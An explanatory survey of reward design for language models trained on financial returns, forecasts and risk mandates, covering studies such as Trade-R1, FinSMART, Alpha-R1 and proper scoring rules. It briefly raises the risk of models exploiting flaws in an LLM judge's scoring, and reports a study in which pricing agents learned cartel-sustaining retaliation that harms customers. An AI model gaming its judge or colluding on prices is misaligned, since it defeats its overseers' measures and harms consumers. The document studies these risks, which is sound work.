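In the US, no trained model matched the untrained model's return of 16.9%. Sun and colleagues emphasise that training with the asymmetric reward earned more there than training on returns alone, 15.3% compared with 12.6%. But the asymmetric result had a standard deviation of 4.3 points across runs, so the 2.7-point gap is about 1.4 standard errors. In China, the gap was 0.1 points. The reasoning check clearly preserved the reasoning score, but there is little evidence that it improved stock picking.

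The spread between runs also understates the uncertainty, because every run traded in the same four months. Those months contain about eight separate ten-day periods, and both markets rose. The untrained Qwen3-8B beat the much larger Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 in China but lost to all three in the US, which suggests that we can learn little from such a short test.

Some of the return in China probably came from taking more risk. The trained models' largest falls from a peak were between 10.9% and 12.0%, compared with 4.2% for the index. The index also had a higher Sharpe ratio (the return above that of a safe investment, divided by its variability), at 3.31 compared with 3.07 for the best trained model. In the US, the ratio was 2.42 for the index and 1.95 for the best trained model.

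Sun and colleagues name only one judge, Doubao-seed-1.8, and don't mention a separate one for the test. The scores of 0.956 and 0.974 therefore seem to come from the same judge that supplied the training reward, and may partly reflect what that judge tends to score highly. The return-only model's fall to 0.437 is more trustworthy, because that model never trained against the judge. Sun and colleagues also stopped training at a preset step, and don't establish whether longer training would have taught the models to exploit flaws in the judge's scoring.

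### FinSMART's reward for reading the news

In *FinSMART*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) used returns to train a model for the narrower task of labelling a news article as positive, neutral or negative for a company. In the version published in July 2026, they replaced human labels with the market's reaction on the day the article appeared. They counted the reaction as up if the stock rose and beat the S&P 500 by more than half a percentage point, as down if it fell and trailed the index by more than half a point, and as neutral otherwise. A stock that falls by 0.2% while the index falls by 2% is therefore neutral, even though it beat the index by 1.8 points.

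| Market reaction | Reward for "positive" | Reward for "neutral" | Reward for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | +2 | −1 | −1.5 |
| Neutral | −1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| Down | −1.5 | −1 | +2 |

The researchers made the reward for a correct neutral label small so that the model wouldn't retreat to "neutral" whenever it was unsure. As a result, the label with the highest expected reward is not always the likeliest one. Suppose that after a certain kind of article, the chances of an up, neutral and down reaction are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The expected rewards are:

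"positive": 0.3 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 1.5 = −0.20

"neutral": −0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.45

"negative": −0.3 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = −0.55

A model that maximised this reward would output "positive" even though a neutral reaction is the most likely outcome. If up and down were equally likely, "neutral" would have the highest expected reward only if its probability were above 53%. This may suit a trader, who earns nothing from a neutral call, but it means readers can't treat the label as the model's best guess.

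GRPO changes the incentive again because it subtracts the mean reward of a group of answers and then divides by the standard deviation. Suppose four of the eight answers to this article say "positive" and four say "neutral". If the stock goes up, their rewards are 2 and −1, which become advantages of +1 and −1. If the reaction is neutral, the rewards are −1 and 0.1, and the advantages are −1 and +1, so a gap of 1.1 counts as much as a gap of 3. If the stock goes down, the rewards are −1.5 and −1, and "neutral" again gets +1. "Neutral" therefore gets the positive advantage 70% of the time, and training pushes the model toward it. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing, which would have kept the asymmetry that the researchers designed.

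### Whether the output is still sentiment

Sentiment usually means the tone of an article or its opinion of a company, but FinSMART's reward depends on how the company's stock does on the day the article appears. If a retailer reports a terrible quarter that is still better than investors feared, its shares may jump, and the reward for "positive" will then be +2, even though a careful human reader would call the article negative. The trained model predicts which kinds of articles appear on days when a stock does well. That may be more useful to a trader than tone, but the model would be the wrong tool for finding out how the press regards the company.

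The strength of the signal also depends on which day's return is used. On articles from The Motley Fool, an investment website, the untrained model's sentiment labels had a correlation of 0.41 with the stock's same-day return relative to the index, but only 0.03 with the next day's. Iacovides and colleagues therefore trained on same-day returns. But articles published after a share price has jumped often mention the jump, so some of the same-day signal may come from moves that had already happened, which a trader couldn't profit from.

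In testing, the researchers avoided this problem by trading the day after publication. They trained on about 30,000 articles from before 2019 and tested on about 325,000 from January 2019 to June 2021. For each day, they simulated buying the 35% of companies with the highest scores and betting against the 35% with the lowest.

| Signal | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Rank correlation with next-day returns |
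|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 69.3% | 1.09 | – |
| FinBERT, an older model | 45.2% | 0.67 | 0.043 |
| FinDPO, trained on human labels | 109.8% | 1.12 | 0.053 |
| FinSMART | 264.9% | 1.97 | 0.061 |
| FinSMART, retrained every six months | 406.2% | 2.41 | 0.065 |

FinSMART's return is 141% higher than that of FinDPO, an earlier model from the same group with the same base model. (The paper's abstract gives 220%, which doesn't match its results.) The rank correlation between each day's scores and companies' next-day returns improved much less. It uses every company that has a score, so it depends less on a few large moves than the return does. FinDPO's correlation is 0.010 higher than FinBERT's, and its return is 65 percentage points higher. FinSMART improved on FinDPO's correlation by only 0.008, but on its return by 155 points. The signal probably improved, but much of the extra profit may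 be due to luck. The study reports neither repeated training runs nor confidence intervals.

The returns also leave out trading costs. A 264.9% total return over about 630 trading days averages 0.42% a day. Replacing the whole portfolio daily would mean selling the old purchases, buying new ones, closing the old bets against companies and opening new ones. If each of these four steps cost 0.1%, the total would be 0.4% a day, nearly the whole profit. Actual costs would be lower if many companies stayed in the portfolio from one day to the next or if trading were cheaper, but a test of a strategy that trades this much should include trading costs.

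The more distinctive advantage of this reward is that it makes retraining easier. Human labels take time and money to collect, but market returns provide a label for each new article by the end of the day. The retrained models had more articles as well as more recent ones, so their improvement doesn't show that recency matters more than quantity.

### Trading-R1 and Alpha-R1

*Trading-R1* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) converts returns into ratings before using them as a reward. It trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write an investment report that ends with one of five ratings, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". To set the correct rating, it divided each stock's returns over the next 3, 7 and 15 days by the stock's recent volatility, so a 3% gain counts for more in a steady stock than in a volatile one. It then combined the three figures, ranked the results and labelled the top 15% "strong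 buy", the next 32% "buy", and so on down to the bottom 3%, "strong sell". Extreme returns can't dominate a reward based on these labels, but the labels are only as informative as the returns behind them.

Training had three stages, which rewarded the structure of the report, then claims supported by quotations, and finally the rating. In a backtest on five companies and an S&P 500 fund, the full method earned more on all six than either imitation or reinforcement learning alone. It earned 8.1% on Nvidia, compared with 3.2% for GPT-4.1, and had the highest return of the models tested on three of the six. The comparison doesn't include buying and holding the shares. The test covered only June to August 2024. The researchers excluded those months from training, but the training data ran until May 2025, so the model may have learned from later news how events in the test period turned out. Xiao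 and colleagues also acknowledge that the model is biased toward buying because they trained it mostly on large, successful companies in a rising market.

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Alpha-R1*, gave the model a smaller decision. Qwen3-8B reads a description of the market and chooses up to ten of 40 factors, which are formulas that score stocks from prices and trading volumes. A fixed statistical model then uses those factors to pick ten stocks and hold them for five days. The reward starts with the portfolio's return relative to the index, r, and subtracts a penalty for poor reasoning:

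reward = r − |r| × penalty

The judge sets the penalty between 0 and 1, and an invalid output loses a further 5 points. With a penalty of 0.5, a 4% gain scores 2 and a 4% loss scores −6, so poor reasoning lowers the reward in both cases. This penalty solves the same problem as Trade-R1's asymmetric formula without its side effect. When the reasoning is perfect, the reward equals the return, so a gamble with an average return of zero has an average reward of zero.

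Without the judge, the number of factors the model chose fell from about ten to about two during training. Jiang and colleagues didn't test that version's returns, so they don't claim that the judge made the model more profitable.

The full model returned 47.9% a year on S&P 500 companies during 2025, compared with 19.3% for holding the index and 12.9% for the untrained model. On CSI 300 companies it returned 40.6%, compared with 22.2% for the index and 15.4% for the untrained model. The differences are large after trading fees, and the test lasted three times as long as Trade-R1's, but one year is still short. A2C, an older kind of reinforcement learning agent in the same comparison, returned 55.7% on small American companies and lost 8.0% on small Chinese ones.

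Jiang and colleagues also allowed for the number of strategies they had tried. Over one year, the standard error of a Sharpe ratio is about 1, so the best of 100 independent strategies with no skill would reach about 2.5 by luck. Their model scored 1.62 on the S&P 500 and 2.23 on the CSI 300. Similar strategies produce fewer lucky extremes, so the true threshold is lower. The deflated Sharpe ratio accounts for this and estimates the probability that the true Sharpe ratio is above the level expected from luck. With their highest count of attempts, 101 to 158 depending on the market, that probability was between 0.39 and 0.85. The result is promising, but the probability is below the usual standard of 0.95, so it doesn't yet rule out a lucky choice among many attempts.

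### What agents learn from profit when they compete

Even a reward that doesn't depend on luck may not show what the model has learned. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, October 2026) studies language models that set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market, where the two prices fully determine profit. Tran and Yu trained a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, with GRPO, rewarding each price based on the profit in that period and the periods that followed.

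A cartel holds together because a firm that undercuts the other can expect a response that makes the cut unprofitable, so high prices alone don't show that two firms are running one. To test for this response, Tran and Yu copied a running market, forced one firm in the copy to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other firm's next prices with those in the original. They trained agents against different rivals and then paired each agent with a copy of itself. The table shows one run of each kind.

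| Rival during training | Prices when paired with a copy | Profit compared with normal competition | Response to a 10% price cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | Close to competitive | About the same | None |
| A firm that copies the agent's last price | Twice the cost | 1.50 times | None, so the cut pays |
| A firm that keeps undercutting | Twice the cost | 1.49 times | Matches the cut in full, so the cut loses money |

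The last two agents charged the same prices and earned nearly the same profits, but had learned different behaviour. One trained against a firm that copied its prices, and learned to avoid cutting prices but not to respond to a rival's cuts. The other trained against a firm that undercut it, and learned to match the cuts. Two agents like the second can keep each other's prices high, which harms customers. The researchers hadn't rewarded this outcome. It arose because matching a rival's cuts was profitable during training.

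The cartel was fragile. Only four of the nine training runs against the undercutting firm produced pairs in which a 10% price cut lost money, and cuts of up to 5% were usually still profitable. In a separate trading market, two models trained against each other earned about as much as a cartel would, but neither responded when the other traded more aggressively, because they had learned a fixed rule that happened to be profitable. These results come from small models in simplified markets, so they don't show how often larger trading agents would collude.

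The experiments also showed that a profit reward can reinforce only the tactics a model tries. A price war would have stopped the undercutting firm and earned more than matching its cuts, but no language model learned to start one unaided. In each of the nine runs, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 opportunities, too rarely for GRPO to reinforce. When Tran and Yu replaced one answer in ten with a price war and trained on the result, the model learned the tactic in all four runs, but in three it used it mostly in situations like those where they had inserted it. A developer who wants a trading model to use a hedge that it almost never proposes would probably also have to put examples into training.

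## Rewarding probability forecasts so that honest uncertainty pays

A probability forecast shows how confident the model is, which a stock pick doesn't, so a designer can reward the model for matching its confidence to the evidence. But the most obvious rewards either don't depend on the model's confidence or teach it to exaggerate.

### Why a reward for being right doesn't teach confidence

Suppose the available evidence implies a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates next month. A forecast gets a reward of 1 if it is above 50% and the bank cuts, or below 50% and the bank doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Forecasts of 51%, 70% and 99% then all get an average reward of 0.7. If every forecast in a GRPO group is above 50%, they all get the same reward whatever the bank does, so the group gives no training signal.

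Another idea is to set the reward equal to the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of p then scores p if the bank cuts and 1 − p if it doesn't. If the model believes a cut is 70% likely, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The model would therefore average 0.70 by claiming certainty, compared with 0.58 by reporting 70%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how a right-or-wrong reward affects a model's confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions whose answers depend on several paragraphs, some of which they had removed, and then measured its calibration error, which compares its stated confidence with how often it is right. Calculating this error involves sorting the answers into bands by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaging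 the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

The model trained only for correctness answered 63.0% of questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that always claimed to be certain would have the same error, since 1 − 0.63 = 0.37. When the researchers added a term that scored the stated confidence, the error fell to 0.03, while accuracy barely changed, at 62.1%. On six other sets of questions, calibration error was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after training for correctness alone, and 0.21 with the extra term.

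### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The term they added was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome:

loss = (p − y)²

Here y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Training uses the negative of this loss as the reward. For the central bank, the expected losses are:

| Forecast | Loss if the bank cuts (70% chance) | Loss if it doesn't (30% chance) | Expected loss |
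|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest forecast has the lowest expected loss. A score with this property for every possible chance is a proper scoring rule, and it is strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The proof for the Brier score takes three lines. If q is the true chance, then

expected loss = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

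= q − 2qp + p²

= q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term in the last line is the uncertainty of the event itself, which no forecast can change. The second is the penalty for reporting something other than q, and it is zero only when p equals q. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the same identity to reward an AI agent for judging its own chance of success.

The logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper. In the central bank example, its expected value is −0.69 for a forecast of 0.5, −0.61 for 0.7, and minus infinity for 1.0, because there is a 30% chance that the model gave the actual outcome a probability of zero. The Brier loss, by contrast, never exceeds 1.

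Developers usually limit the logarithmic penalty, for example by treating any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, prove that the score is then no longer strictly proper. This matters only for very rare events. If an event's true probability is below the cutoff, a forecast of zero scores better than an accurate one.

Damani and colleagues warn that the logarithmic penalty can do more damage when a model chooses an answer as well as stating its confidence. Suppose a model must name a stock that will beat the index and say how likely it is to do so. It earns 1 if the stock succeeds, plus the logarithmic score of its confidence. A stock with an even chance, named with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A stock that is certain to fail, named with zero confidence, earns 0, so training would favour the stock that is certain to fail.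 With the Brier score, the first stock earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 on average and the second still earns 0.

### An early forecaster trained on outcomes

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (May 2025) used the Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's reasoning model. The training data was 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money on events. The prompt for each question included news headlines from before a randomly chosen date. Training went through the questions in date order and only once, because a second pass would have let the model memorise the outcomes. The test used 1,265 later questions.

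Standard GRPO drove the forecasts toward the extremes. Forecasts below 10% or above 90% made up 39.3% of the total, and many forecasts were exactly 0 or 1. One question was whether President Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during an appearance with President Macron. The model's reasoning described this as extremely unlikely, and its forecast was 0.000.

When the researchers stopped dividing by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers switched between English and Chinese or broke into fragments. The researchers then penalized gibberish and missing explanations, and mixed in roughly 100,000 computer-generated questions. Gibberish became rarer, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

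| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, no division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that subtracts a baseline from the reward without dividing. The model trained with it had a statistically significant lead over o1, a much larger model. But its forecasts were averaged in sets of seven, which usually helps, and the study doesn't report doing the same for o1. The GRPO model's lead over o1 wasn't significant. Both trained models were clearly better than the untrained one and clearly worse than the market.

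### How dividing by the standard deviation undoes a proper score

The drift to extremes follows from the arithmetic of GRPO. Suppose the central bank's true chance of cutting is still 0.7, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.6 and 0.9. Neither is the honest forecast, but 0.6 is closer.

If the bank cuts, the rewards are −0.16 for the forecast of 0.6 and −0.01 for the forecast of 0.9. If it doesn't, they are −0.36 and −0.81. The table shows the results after subtracting the group's mean, and then after also dividing by its standard deviation.

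| | Bank cuts (70%) | Bank doesn't cut (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 0.6, mean subtracted | −0.075 | +0.225 | +0.015 |
| Forecast of 0.9, mean subtracted | +0.075 | −0.225 | −0.015 |
| Forecast of 0.6, also divided | −1 | +1 | −0.4 |
| Forecast of 0.9, also divided | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

When only the mean is subtracted, training favours 0.6. The bolder forecast wins more often, but its losses are much larger than its wins. In a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss count as 1, so training favours whichever forecast wins more often. If the event is more likely than not, that is always the higher forecast. The proper score then works much like a reward for being on the right side of 50%.

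In larger groups, the division still removes the difference in scale between the two outcomes. Ye and colleagues derive the probability that training then aims for:

target = (q ÷ s₁) ÷ (q ÷ s₁ + (1 − q) ÷ s₀)

Here s₁ is the standard deviation of the rewards when the event happens, and s₀ is the standard deviation when it doesn't. If the two are equal, the target is q. The next table applies the formula to large groups split evenly between two forecasts, with q still at 0.7.

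| Forecasts in the group | s₁ | s₀ | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.875 |
| 0.8 and 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.131 | 0.94 |

Training pushes a model toward 0.84 even when its forecasts centre on the honest 0.7. As the forecasts rise, the target also rises and stays above them. With more than two possible outcomes, the distortion can also flatten the forecasts or shift probability between outcomes.

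Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found this feedback loop in experiments using the logarithmic score, and calculated a similar bias for the Brier score. On simulated questions with known probabilities, forecasts made with the division went to the allowed limits of 1% or 99%, and the calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. When they trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of real genetic experiments, the error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same either way, at 67% and 68%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

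Ye and colleagues tested the division on event forecasts, using a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air. Many of their questions had several possible answers, so their Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them and runs from 0 (best) to 2. With a Brier reward, the model scored 0.763 with the division and 0.673 without it. About half of that gap came from answers that the software couldn't read, which got the worst possible score and were much more common with the division. With a logarithmic reward, unreadable answers were rare in both runs, so the comparison is clearer. The Brier scores were 0.779 with the division and 0.687 without it. The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse.

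### Five proper rules compared

Every strictly proper rule rewards honesty on average. In August 2026, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues tested whether the choice between these rules still matters in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, training OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with five of them. They used Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so that the reward would keep the scale of the scoring rule. They also omitted the KL penalty, because it would have sacrificed forecast quality to keep the model close to the original.

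A proper scoring rule adds up the losses of many imagined decision-makers, each of whom acts only if the forecast is above her own threshold, c. She loses c if she acts and the event doesn't happen, and 1 − c if she doesn't act and it does, so acting makes sense exactly when the true chance is above c. The five rules differ in how much weight they give each threshold. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to those near 0 and 1. The spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), gives moderately more weight to thresholds near the middle. Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight below 40%, and Beta(8,8) puts nearly all of it between 25% and 75%.

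The researchers built 8,041 yes-or-no questions from news between July 2024 and January 2026, using 7,076 for training and 965 for testing. One question was whether annual US consumer price inflation would be at least 4.0% in the March 2026 report. Others concerned politics, geopolitics, business, science and sport. The prompt included summaries of news from before the forecast date, and each model made five forecasts per test question.

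The table also gives each model's ranking ability. This is the chance that the model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking ability | Average answer length, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
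| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training with each of the five rewards improved on the untrained model. Of the test events, 28.5% happened, so a forecaster who said 28.5% every time would have perfect calibration, no ranking ability, and a Brier score of 0.204. The untrained model's Brier score was 0.018 lower than that, and the best trained model's was 0.039 lower.

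The differences between the rules are much less certain, because the main comparison used only one training run for each. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier conditions three times, the Brier model's lead disappeared. Brier scores averaged 0.1651 for the logarithmic reward and 0.1662 for the Brier reward, and average ranking ability was identical. The three Brier runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, a wider spread than the gaps between the top four rules in the table. The logarithmic reward kept its lead in calibration, with an average error of 0.043 compared with 0.066, although one of its runs was no better than the Brier runs.

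The researchers also estimated how much of the improvement came from less bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), more information (variation that tracks what happens) and less noise (variation that doesn't). Training with the Brier reward cut the model's expected score by about 10%, of which 5.8 points came from less bias, 3.7 from more information and 0.4 from less noise. With the logarithmic reward, the figures were 6.1, 1.3 and 2.6. In the repeated runs too, the Brier reward added more information and the logarithmic reward removed more noise.

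Asking a model several times can reduce noise without training. Taking the median of the untrained model's five forecasts improved its score from 0.1861 to 0.1788, about a third of the gain from Brier training. The Brier model's extra information may come simply from reasoning about the news for longer, since its answers were more than twice as long as the logarithmic model's. But longer answers aren't always better, as the longest came from the worst of the five trained models.

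A large share of the gain came from bias, which is a reason for caution in finance. The trained models gave low probabilities more often than the untrained one, which suits a question set where most events don't happen. The same tendency would hurt on questions such as whether a stock will beat its index, where the answer is yes about half the time. The study doesn't report results by subject, so the gain on economic questions could be larger or smaller than the average.

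### Learning more from each event

A single outcome is a noisy measure of an event's probability. If an event has a 70% chance, its label of 1 or 0 has a standard deviation of about 0.46 (the square root of 0.21). In an Oxford thesis, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained small models on past events with outcomes as the target and found that they ended up answering 50% to every question.

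Levy then switched the target to Polymarket's current prices. A price typically within five percentage points of the true chance is as accurate as the average outcome of 84 similar events (0.21 ÷ 0.05²). On this target, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's error fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, Levy also measured the error against market prices, so the result shows that the model learned to agree with the market but doesn't show that it predicted events better. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets keeping GRPO's division in the outcome-based experiments and says this weakens those results.

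A model rewarded for matching prices is also not rewarded for improving on them, which seriously limits its use to an investor looking for mistakes in the market. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, therefore recommend using prices alongside outcomes. They favour prices where similar events are rare, such as presidential elections, and outcomes where there are many, because the noise in outcomes then averages out. They describe an earlier compromise that counted a forecast as correct if it lay between the market price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome, but under that rule a model that repeats the price is always counted as correct.

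Ye and colleagues got more training data from each outcome by having the model forecast the same event on several dates. For each forecast, the model could search only news articles published by that date, and each forecast received its own Brier reward once the outcome was known. Training on 1,028 events with one date each improved the score from 0.731 to 0.668. Training on all 3,965 event-date pairs improved it to 0.626, about level with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The additional dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

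They also separated the effect of better research from that of better probabilities by swapping the articles that the trained and untrained models had found. When both models read the same articles, the trained model did better by about 0.06. Giving the same model the trained model's articles instead of the untrained model's improved its forecasts by only 0.01 to 0.02. The trained model was 0.035 better even without articles, so much of what it had learned was a better sense of how likely things are in general.

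### From a probability to a decision

A forecast's score doesn't measure whether the forecast leads to a good decision. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if the central bank cuts rates. If the true chance is 62% and the model says 58%, the error adds only 0.0016 to its expected Brier loss, but the investor misses a profitable purchase. If the true chance is 80% and the model says 95%, the error adds 0.0225, about fourteen times as much, but the investor still rightly buys. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the M6 forecasting competition also drew attention to the difference between predictive skill and profitable decisions.

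*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* tested its forecasts with simulated bets. For each of the 1,265 questions, the simulation bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to the model's forecast, and added a cent for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on purchases of $433, compared with $39 for o1. It made this profit despite a much worse Brier score than the market's, because nearly all of it came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market price was further from 50%, the model's bets did no better than chance. An investor could use this pattern to decide when to rely on the model, but a single average score hides it.

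The simulation always bought one share, so it couldn't test how much to stake. Suppose the contract costs 60 cents and the model correctly forecasts a 70% chance that it pays out. An investor who repeatedly stakes all her money on bets like this multiplies it by an average of 1.17 each time (0.7 ÷ 0.6). After ten independent bets, her average wealth is 4.7 times what she started with, but there is a 97% chance that she has nothing left.

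## Writing an investor's attitude to risk into the reward

A reward equal to the average return would favour staking everything on every good bet, because it includes no penalty for the near-certainty of ruin. A mandate sets that penalty by stating how much return the investor would give up to avoid risk. To train a model on a mandate, a designer has to turn it into a formula, and small changes in the formula can lead to different portfolios.

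### From a mandate to a formula

A common formula scores a decision by its average return minus a multiple of its variance:

score = mean − φ × variance

The risk weight, φ, is larger for a more cautious investor. Suppose an asset gains 30% or loses 10% with equal probability. Its mean return is 0.1, its standard deviation is 0.2, and its variance is 0.04. An investor who holds u times her capital in the asset (borrowing if u is above 1) multiplies the mean by u and the variance by u². If φ is 1, then

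score = 0.1u − 0.04u²

This is highest at u = 1.25, so the mandate tells her to borrow a quarter of her capital and invest it too.

Variance is awkward to use in a reward because it measures distance from the mean, which a single return doesn't reveal. A convenient substitute is to penalise the squared return, which software can compute from one outcome. The average squared return here is 0.05, the variance plus the square of the mean. The average reward becomes 0.1u − 0.05u², which is highest at u = 1.00. A model that learned this reward perfectly would hold a fifth less than the mandate implies, because the penalty includes the square of the expected return as if it were risk.

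Tavakoli and colleagues give a correction for returns that are independent from one period to the next:

corrected risk weight = φ × variance ÷ (variance + mean²)

In the example, this is 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8, so the penalty is 0.8 × 0.05u² = 0.04u² and the best holding is again 1.25. The effect of the correction depends on the length of the period. For a stock with a daily mean return of 0.04% and a standard deviation of 1%, the correction changes the risk weight by less than 0.2%.

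Trading costs need the same correction. Suppose the investor starts with nothing and pays 0.02 for each unit she buys. The mandate's score is then 0.08u − 0.04u², and the best holding is 1.00. The general correction divides the risk weight by 1 + 2φ × (expected return of the best portfolio), which is 1.2 here. If the designer divides only the risk weight, the reward is highest at a holding of 0.96, because costs count for 20% more than they should. If the designer also divides the costs by 1.2, the reward is highest at 1.00 again.

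This correction uses the expected return of the best portfolio, which the designer doesn't know in advance. An older method, mean-variance policy iteration, starts from a guess and repeats the calculation, using each result as the next guess. In the example without costs, a first guess of 1.00 leads to 1.20, then 1.24, then 1.248.

### Rewards that ignore later periods

Many mandates concern wealth at the end of several periods. A reward that scores each period separately then leaves out how today's return relates to later prospects. Suppose that losses today tend to come just before better opportunities, so that the covariance between today's return and later expected gains is −0.01. Holding more of the asset today then makes final wealth steadier, because its gains and losses partly offset the changes in later prospects. The score gains an extra term:

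score = 0.1u − 0.04u² − 2φ × covariance × u

The best holding rises to 1.5. If the covariance were +0.01, it would fall to 1.0. A short-sighted reward gives 1.25 in both cases.

Variance creates another difficulty over several periods because the plan that scores best at the start may not score best halfway through. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore aim for an equilibrium, a set of holdings in which no change at any single date would improve the score from that date on if the later holdings stayed the same.

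### Separating a wrong reward from unfinished learning

An agent can miss this equilibrium because its reward is wrong or because it hasn't learned the reward well. Tavakoli and colleagues derive a bound that separates the two. For each date and market state,

√(largest gain from one change) ≤ actor term + reward term + critic term

The actor term measures how far the agent is from the best action under its own reward. The reward term measures how much that reward pushes the action in a different direction from the mandate. The critic term covers errors in the agent's estimates of later gains, and is zero when there is only one period. Each of the first two terms is a slope, the rate at which a score changes with the holding, divided by 2 × √φ × the standard deviation.

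An agent that has fully learned the squared-return reward holds 1.00. That reward has a slope of zero there, so the actor term is zero. The mandate's score has a slope of 0.02, so the reward term is 0.02 ÷ 0.4 = 0.05. Its square is 0.0025, which is exactly how much the mandate's score would rise if the holding moved to 1.25. The table adds two agents whose training stopped early.

| Reward used in training | Holding | Actor term | Reward term | Bound on the gain | Actual gain |
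|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared return, fully learned | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Mandate, stopped early | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0009 |
| Squared return, stopped early | 1.10 | 0.025 | 0.055 | 0.0064 | 0.0009 |

More training would help the second agent but hurt the third, because it would move the third agent's holding from 1.10 to 1.00. The third agent's two errors partly cancel, but the bound adds them, so it overstates the possible gain.

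If the bound is 0.001, no single change of holding could raise the mandate's score by more than 0.001. The bound applies to the score rather than to profit, and it doesn't cover several changes made together. Computing it doesn't require knowing the correct holdings. Harmless errors, such as overestimating later gains by the same amount in every market state, don't affect it. In one constructed example, the agent's own estimates showed no room for improvement, although a single change could gain 0.103. The bound was 0.897, which revealed the problem but was almost nine times the possible gain.

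### What the short-sighted reward cost

The main experiment used nine simulated markets, each with two states that differed in expected returns. The simulator drew two outcomes for each situation, so the researchers could use half the squared difference between them to estimate the variance without knowing the mean. For the asset above, the two draws differ by 0.4 half the time and are equal otherwise, so the estimate averages 0.04. Real markets supply only one outcome for each date.

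The researchers trained one agent on a short-sighted reward and another on a reward that included the covariance with later gains. They repeated this 20 times in each market. Policy distance measures how far an agent's holdings were from the correct ones over the whole period.

| Reward | Policy distance | Largest gain from one change |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 0.610 | 0.00320 |
| Including later gains | 0.249 | 0.00059 |

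The fuller reward reduced the distance by 59.2% and the possible gain by 81.4%. In a separate comparison using PPO, the reductions were 33.3% and 49.8%.

A bad reward can be hard to detect when data is scarce, as results from a simpler learner without neural networks show. With 128 samples per situation, the distances were 1.50 for the short-sighted reward and 1.44 for the fuller one. With 8,192 samples, they were 0.59 and 0.16. A designer who compared the rewards only in short runs might have concluded that the choice hardly mattered.

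Checking an agent without knowing the market's true probabilities takes much more data. In one example, the researchers set a tolerance of 0.001 and used 786,432 fresh observations from a market with two states and 12 periods. The agent's true largest gain was 0.0005, within the tolerance, but the bound from the data was 0.0050, so the check was inconclusive.

### A faithful reward on historical data

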